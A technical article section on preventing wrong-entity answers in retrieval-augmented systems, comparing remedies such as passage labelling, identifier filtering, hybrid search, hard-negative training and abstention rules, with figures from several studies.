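Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if wrong-entity answers are rare. Suppose that it has 95% recall and also flags 5% of all other answers. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong-entity answers, then

share of flags that are right = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, first with the 7.8% rate from the deployed clinical system and then with a rate of 2%.

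| | 7.8% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-entity answers | 78 | 20 |
| Wrong-entity answers flagged | 74 | 19 |
| Other answers flagged | 46 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 28% |

For 62% of the flags to be right when only 2% of answers are wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2%. If the checker had *SEVA*'s error rates on ClearFacts, only about 15% of its flags would be right when 7.8% of answers are wrong, and about 4% when 2% are wrong. Yeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in those of their biographies that had few false items, where every uncertainty score they tested had an F1 of only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

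False alarms are more common in longer answers. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole answer. If the mistakes are independent, a correct answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To flag only 5% of such answers, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of correct claims. Developers should measure false alarms on complete answers of realistic length.

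The test answers should also include wrong-entity errors in which the figure matches the cited passage. A developer can create these by taking a correct answer and replacing both its figure and its cited passage with those of a similar entity. The test should include correct answers that use aliases, group reports or class-level evidence as well, since an entity check is most likely to flag those by mistake.

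## Preventing wrong-entity answers

The entity check catches a wrong answer after the model has written it. Preventing the error earlier is usually better, because a generator that receives only the right tenant's lease has no other notice period to copy. Developers can intervene in indexing the documents, interpreting the question, running the search, training the retriever or generator, or deciding whether to answer.

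### Labelling passages during indexing

The indexing program can identify each passage's source document, but it may store only the passage's text and vector. The most basic remedy is to also store an entity identifier, such as a company number, a lease number or an element's atomic number. The identifier doesn't change the ranking by itself, but search filters and entity checks depend on it. A plain name is a poor substitute because several entities can share it, like the three Johns in the personal-memory study.

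Labelling each passage with its entity takes little work if the collection already has one folder per tenant or company. In a collection of news articles, a program has to recognise the entities in the text, and its mistakes end up in the labels. A passage about several entities needs several identifiers, but these don't show which row of a table belongs to which entity. If a company files a report every year, each passage also needs a date.

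Developers can also add identifying information to the text of each passage, which changes its embedding. In summary-augmented chunking, Reuter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarize each legal document in about 150 characters, then put the summary in front of every passage from that document before embedding the passage. The summary of Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement names the company and says the agreement protects information shared at a meeting. With the summaries added, the search that had returned ROI Corporation's heading instead returned Evelozcity's clause on independently developed information.

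Across the four types of legal document, the summaries roughly halved the share of passages that came from the wrong document. These averages also show that the lengths of the passage and the summary both matter.

| Passage length (characters) | Summary length (characters) | Passages from the wrong document | Correct text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 20.7% | 23.4% |
| 200 | 300 | 23.5% | 22.9% |
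| 500 | 150 | 19.3% | 41.8% |
| 500 | 300 | 20.6% | 37.8% |
| 800 | 150 | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| 800 | 300 | 29.7% | 43.9% |

A 150-character summary makes up 23% of the combined text when added to a 500-character passage but only 16% when added to an 800-character one, so the names in it probably have less influence on the longer passage's vector. Lengthening the summary doesn't always help, because every passage of an agreement has the same summary, and a long one makes the passages more alike and the right clause harder to find. This may be why doubling the summary's length reduced the correct text retrieved from 500-character passages.

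Two legal experts helped design a more detailed prompt for summaries covering features such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. These summaries did not improve retrieval overall. For the Evelozcity question, the search found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which does not answer the question.

The method needs one call to a language model per document. Anthropic's contextual retrieval needs many more because it adds a separate explanation to each passage. Summaries cannot tell documents apart if they leave out the detail that differs, such as the year of a filing or the flat number in two leases between the same landlord and tenant. Non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies still had especially high mismatch rates with summaries. Reuter and colleagues tested only retrieval, so the effect on wrong-entity answers is unknown.

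For leases, the label could combine existing data, such as the tenant's name, the address and the year. This would take less computation than generating a summary and would always include the distinguishing details. The label should stay attached when the passage goes to the generator. "Potassium: Its melting point is 63.7 C" is much harder to mistake for a fact about sodium than the same sentence without the label.

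### Working out which entity the user means

Identifiers help only if the system can match the question to one of them. It can look up the name in a list of entities and their aliases. If several entities match, other details in the question, such as an address or a date, may rule out all but one. Matching on part of a name is risky, as the Monica Lozano mix-up in the company-filings study showed.

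If several candidates remain, the system can ask the user. Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, built this option into a memory system for sales assistants. Their examples include two fictitious companies, Zephyron Cloud Solutions, with a revenue of $5.1 billion, and Zephyron Cloud Systems, with $18 million. Some memory systems merge records that appear to describe the same company. DISCERN keeps them separate and links them as similar if this score is above a threshold:

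score = 0.6 × overlap of the names + 0.4 × cosine similarity of their embeddings

The overlap is the number of elements that two names share, divided by the number of distinct elements across the two names. If the elements are words, the two Zephyron names share two out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. With a cosine of 0.9, the score is 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. An unnecessary link only gives the system one more candidate to rule out, but mistakenly merging two entities could permanently attach the $18 million to the wrong company.

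When a user asks a question, a language model searches the memory for companies that fit. What it does next depends on the result:

- If two or more companies fit, it asks which one the user means.
- If one company fits and the memory has the requested fact, it answers, and mentions the earlier value if the fact has changed.
- If no company fits, or the memory lacks the requested fact, it declines.

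The model must look for similar names before it answers a question about "Zephyron". It can skip this step if the user gives a full name, so the rule may not prevent it from confusing two people who are both called Michael Jordan.

Ahuja and colleagues tested DISCERN against eight other systems on ENT-310, their own set of 310 questions about invented sales conversations. In 15 of the questions, the company was ambiguous, and the system should have asked which one was meant. DISCERN asked in about 12 of the 15 (80%), and the best of the other systems asked in 6. With so few questions, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

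Another 71 questions tested whether a fact about a similar company got into the answer. DISCERN answered 81.7% of these correctly, compared with 83.1% for ordinary dense search and 90.1% for an agent that could search several times. Storing similar companies separately did not make DISCERN's answers about them more accurate than those of simpler systems, so its strength is in noticing ambiguity.

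Clarifying questions slow the user down. The system can avoid some of them by first looking up the answer for every candidate. If both of a tenant's leases have a notice period of three months, it doesn't matter which one the user meant. If the answers differ but are short, the system can give all of them, each with the full name of its entity, although the older models in the *AmbigDocs* test often left entities out or merged them.

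### Filtering and combining searches

Once the system has the identifier, it should limit the search to passages with that identifier before ranking them. In the company-filings study, all eight passages retrieved for the question about Moderna came from other companies, so filtering them afterwards would have left nothing. Filtering before ranking puts Moderna's best passage at the top, however many other companies are in the collection.

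But if the system misinterprets the question and filters for the wrong lease, the generator receives passages only from that lease, which is when models are most likely to give a wrong-entity answer. In the earlier invented example, a system without a filter gave wrong-entity answers to 56 of 1,000 questions, and to half of the questions where it found only a wrong lease. If a filter picks the wrong lease for 3% of questions and the right one for the rest, the generator receives only a wrong lease for 30 questions and, at the same rate, gives about 15 wrong-entity answers. The filter reduces these errors as long as it picks the wrong lease for fewer than about 11% of questions.

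Filters can also remove passages that the answer needs. The personal-memory filter removed nearly all the relevant facts about people other than the message's recipient. If a question compares two tenants, the filter must include both of their identifiers, and if it is about a subsidiary, the filter may also need the parent company's. Developers can raise the scores of matching passages instead of excluding all others. This loses less evidence, but a wrong-entity passage can still rank first.

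Combined keyword and dense search needs no identifiers. A common way to merge the two rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage the score

score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + dense rank)

Suppose the right lease ranks first in the keyword search and fourth in the dense search, while another tenant's lease ranks fifth in the keyword search and first in the dense search. The right lease scores 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320, slightly higher than the other lease's 1/65 + 1/61 = 0.0318.

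Combining BM25 with dense search seems to help most with error codes and rare names. The gains are small in collections of similar documents. In Reuter and colleagues' search with summaries, giving BM25 a quarter of the weight avoided the loss of correct text seen at larger weights, but reduced the share of passages from the wrong document by only 0.2 percentage points. On the 71 ENT-310 questions about similar companies, a system answered 81.7% correctly with combined search, slightly less than with dense search alone, and 71.8% with BM25.

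Neither search can tell two entities apart by name when the passage omits the name or the entities share it. A reranker has the same limits, and the wrong passages that remain after reranking tend to be the most misleading.

### Training the retriever on similar entities

Developers who train their own embedding model can use passages about similar entities as negatives, which teaches the model to separate them. The best evidence that this works is the large rise in margins that Narayana and colleagues measured on synthetic business and personal records.

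A collection with entity identifiers already contains suitable negatives. For a question about sodium's melting point, the potassium page is a real text written in the right style but about the wrong element. The usual method takes high-ranking passages that nobody has marked as correct as negatives. Some of them do answer the question, so training pushes correct passages away from it. Choosing negatives by identifier avoids this problem, but passages that compare several elements should be checked first because they may contain the answer.

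If the collection has too few similar passages, a language model can write some. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025) generated four wrong passages for each question, ranging from very similar to loosely related. One question asks for the Latin name of sodium, which is natrium. The most similar wrong passage gives sodium the Latin name, symbol and atomic number of potassium (kalium, K and 19). A less similar one gives the Latin name of hydrogen and correctly attributes it to hydrogen.

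The hydrogen passage is probably the better kind of negative for preventing wrong-entity retrieval. A real page about potassium names potassium, so the retriever can learn to use the name to tell it from a page about sodium. The kalium passage names sodium, as the right passage does, so the retriever can reject it only by recognising that its facts are wrong. A negative that says "The Latin name for potassium is kalium" would be closer to what a search returns.

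Pan and colleagues got the best results by starting with the easiest negatives and moving to harder ones. Training only on the hardest negatives was less effective, perhaps because the model cannot yet distinguish them from correct passages early in training. On 56 standard embedding tasks, their model trained on synthetic data averaged 64.5, compared with 63.1 for an earlier method that used the same amount of generated text. Part of that gain may come from a new way of pooling the token vectors, and the tasks do not measure confusion between entities.

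Generated negatives can also do serious damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, trained a small embedding model with 15 wrong passages per question from a keyword search, three generated ones, or both. The scores below are NDCG@10, out of 100, which is higher when right passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Wrong passages used in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
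|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the keyword search | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with the researchers' corrections | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Training on generated negatives alone made the retriever useless, and adding them to real ones lowered the score on three of the four sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise the style of generated text instead of judging whether a passage answered the question. About 24% of the generated passages fell into groups in the vector space that contained only generated text. Pan and colleagues' model may have avoided this problem because a language model also wrote the right passages in their synthetic data, so the model couldn't use style to identify the wrong ones.

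The generated passages also worked better when they changed a specific fact, such as the entity or the date, than when they drifted into general background. For their first correction, Zhang and colleagues therefore had the language model list what a passage must contain to answer the question, then write one that meets all but one of those requirements. For example, the model might replace an enzyme with a related one while imitating the style of real documents. The second correction added a term to the training loss that spreads out the generated passages' similarity scores, so that the score no longer indicates where a passage came from. On TriviaQA, leaving out either correction lowered performance by one to two points.

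Generated training data can cause the confusion it is meant to prevent. In *REPAIR*, Oh and Kim (2026) inspected part of another group's biomedical training set and found questions that named the wrong entity. One asked which myeloma cell line carries BCL1, but the passage marked as correct was about BCL2 proteins. Training on this pair moves questions about BCL1 closer to passages about BCL2. Another question asked about the enzyme CDK6, while its passage was about CDK4, though this example is less clear because the passage also mentions inhibiting "CDK4/6".

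Oh and Kim did not measure how common these swaps are. Developers can catch many of them by checking that the entity in each generated question also appears in the passage marked as correct.

Their own method, REPAIR, uses real papers instead. It selects the 40% of training questions with the smallest margins and finds concepts that are common in high-ranking wrong documents but rare in the right ones. It then searches scientific databases for papers on these concepts. A paper's title becomes a new question, and its text becomes the right passage. The negative is the similar search result that the current retriever scores highest.

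After two rounds, the average score on five scientific tests rose from 0.530 to 0.583 for the smallest model and from 0.559 to 0.623 for the largest. The training set also grew from 2.5 million to 4 million pairs, which may explain part of the improvement. In a fairer comparison, Oh and Kim trained two versions of each of four other models, one on their own data and one on the other group's. The versions trained on Oh and Kim's data had average scores 0.007 to 0.019 higher. The two rounds took about 52 GPU-hours for the largest model.

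These tests mostly measure general retrieval. The most relevant one, MeSH, measures how well a model finds the right entry in a medical thesaurus. The largest REPAIR model ranked the right entry first 51.0% of the time, against 49.8% for the other group's largest model. REPAIR also cannot create training examples for concepts its databases do not cover, and its negatives do not have to be about a similar entity. In one published example, both passages are about lactic acid or its polymers.

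After any such training, the developer must re-embed the whole collection. Accuracy on other questions may also fall, as it did when DPR was trained on questions about birthplaces. Training cannot separate passages that neither name their entity nor give any other detail that identifies it.

### Training the generator and removing misleading passages

If a wrong-entity passage still reaches the prompt, the generator has to ignore it. In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B to do this. They had a language model rewrite a real passage with different names, places or dates, and reword the question so that both passages seemed to answer it. They used another prompt to rate the pairs and kept those that were sufficiently misleading, which left 2,589 training examples. Another 7,753 examples taught the model to plan its reasoning before answering.

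Each model's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of false ones. Training raised the average score across 12 question sets from 78.4 to 83.8. Results on the 643-question CRAG set show the effect of the altered passages.

| Training | Correct | False | No complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning examples | 59.3% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Reasoning examples and altered passages | 62.1% | 22.9% | 15.1% |

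The altered passages increased correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, or about 18 questions, but reduced false answers by only 0.3 points, or about two questions. In this test, the extra training mainly helped the model answer questions it would otherwise have left unanswered. Kachuee and colleagues also report results for the altered passages alone, but the three percentages total only 97.9%, so that comparison is unreliable.

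The training made results worse on some datasets. On FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports, the score fell from 83 to 71, and false answers rose from 6 to 10 out of 100. But on TAT-QA, which also uses financial documents, the score rose from 77 to 90. A developer who works with company filings should therefore test the model with and without the training on their own questions. Rewriting the questions is also risky because, if a new question no longer identifies one entity, the training rewards the model for guessing when it should ask which entity is meant.

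*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) uses a separate classifier, called Sieve, to detect misleading passages. Sieve processes the question and five retrieved passages together and estimates the probability that one of the passages is misleading. If the probability is 50% or higher, the system does not answer. Otherwise, a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Sage, outputs either an answer or a statement that the evidence is missing. Sieve has only 149 million parameters, so it adds little computation.

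The researchers created three kinds of misleading document. One kind gives a wrong entity as the answer, another denies the right answer, and the third moves the statement to a different subject. The third kind is closest to a wrong-entity passage. On MedQA, a collection of medical questions, a version of Sieve trained with medical examples detected only 63% of the sets that contained such a document. It let through 96% of the sets that had the right evidence and nothing misleading.

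Won and colleagues compared the whole system with DTA-chatQA, a single model trained to abstain, on 491 MedQA questions. The new system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for DTA-chatQA, and 289 correct refusals, compared with 108. But on the 116 questions whose passages contained the answer and nothing misleading, it refused about 16 instead of 10 and answered about 46 correctly instead of 54.

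The fall in wrong answers overstates the benefit for confusable entities. The researchers counted every answer as wrong if the passages included a misleading document, even if the answer was correct. But the right passage was also included, and Wang and colleagues found that models rarely answer with a fact about a similar entity when they have the right passage too. A system that refuses every question with a misleading document among its passages would lose many correct answers.

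Removing the misleading passage and then answering makes more sense. Won and colleagues tried this by leaving out each of the five passages in turn and running Sieve again on the other four. On the questions Sieve had flagged, accuracy reached 86.7% in one set and 94.3% in another. However, Sieve depends on the number of passages it was trained with. With three or seven passages instead of five, the system's overall accuracy on one set fell from 79.6% to about 67%. If the passages have reliable identifiers, a developer can use them to remove passages about other entities without a classifier.

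The study's misleading sets always contained the right passage, so it did not separately test the most dangerous case, in which every passage is about a similar entity.

### Declining when only a neighbour's evidence turns up

The generator is least reliable when it has only passages about a similar entity, so the safest rule for this case bypasses the generator. Before generation, the system counts the retrieved passages whose identifier matches the entity in the question. If there are none, it replies that it found nothing about that entity. It should not delete the similar entity's passages and let the generator continue, because the clinical models in Caruzzo and colleagues' study then made up their evidence.

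Like a strict entity check, this rule would reject valid evidence about a drug's class or a subsidiary's parent company. To prevent this, the list of identifiers has to link each drug to its class and each subsidiary to its parent.

Telling the model to answer "I don't know" when the information is insufficient is easier but less precise. Kachuee and colleagues compared two similar prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, one of which emphasized this instruction more. The emphasis reduced false answers from 18.7% to 15.5%, but also correct ones from 69.2% to 63.2%. The system lost almost two correct answers for every false one it avoided, which may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a product catalogue.

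ENT-310 measures the same trade-off for complete systems. It includes 100 questions whose answers are not in the stored conversations. Some are about a real customer but ask for a fact that the conversations never mention, and others are about a company that never came up but has a similar name to one that did.

| System | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
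| DISCERN | 91% | 2.9% |
| Agent that can search several times | 62% | 1.4% |
| Dense search | 76% | 9.0% |
| BM25 | 86% | 16.2% |
| Combined search | 79% | 10.0% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 99% | 86.7% |

Mem0 declined nearly every unanswerable question, but only because it declined almost everything, which is why the second column is necessary. DISCERN did much better. It must search for evidence before it may decline, and when the exact company is missing but a similar name exists, it checks with the user. The scores don't separate the two kinds of unanswerable question, so DISCERN's rate for similar company names could be higher or lower than 91%.

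DISCERN's extra caution is more useful when users ask unanswerable questions often. Almost a third of the questions in ENT-310 are unanswerable, and DISCERN declined 29 more of these than the searching agent did, while refusing only about 3 more answerable ones. If only 5% of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same rates would mean about 14 more correct refusals and about 14 more mistaken ones. Systems that receive few unanswerable questions therefore need a very low rate of mistaken refusals, and the abstention gate in the personal-memory study would be far too strict for them.

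### Choosing the first remedy

The tests of retrieval and of the generator show where a system fails, and the best first remedy depends on the result.

| Observed fault | First remedy | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages don't name their entity | Add a label or short document summary to each passage | Embedding the collection again |
| The question fits several entities | Ask the user, unless the answer is the same for all of them | An extra step for the user |
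| The question names one entity, but the search returns others | Filter by identifier before ranking | Only wrong passages if the system picks the wrong identifier |
| The entity is right, but the year or version is wrong | Add the date or version to the filter | Missing or incorrect dates |
| Keyword search finds the right passage and dense search does not | Combine the two | Less of the right text if keywords get too much weight |
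| Both searches confuse similar entities, and reliable filtering is impossible | Train the retriever with real passages about similar entities as negatives | Possible loss of accuracy on other questions |
| The right passage is in the prompt, but the answer uses a neighbour's fact | Label the passages and remove those about other entities | Loss of passages needed for comparisons |
| Only a neighbour's passages are available, and the system answers anyway | Decline unless an identifier matches | Refusals when evidence about a group or class would apply |
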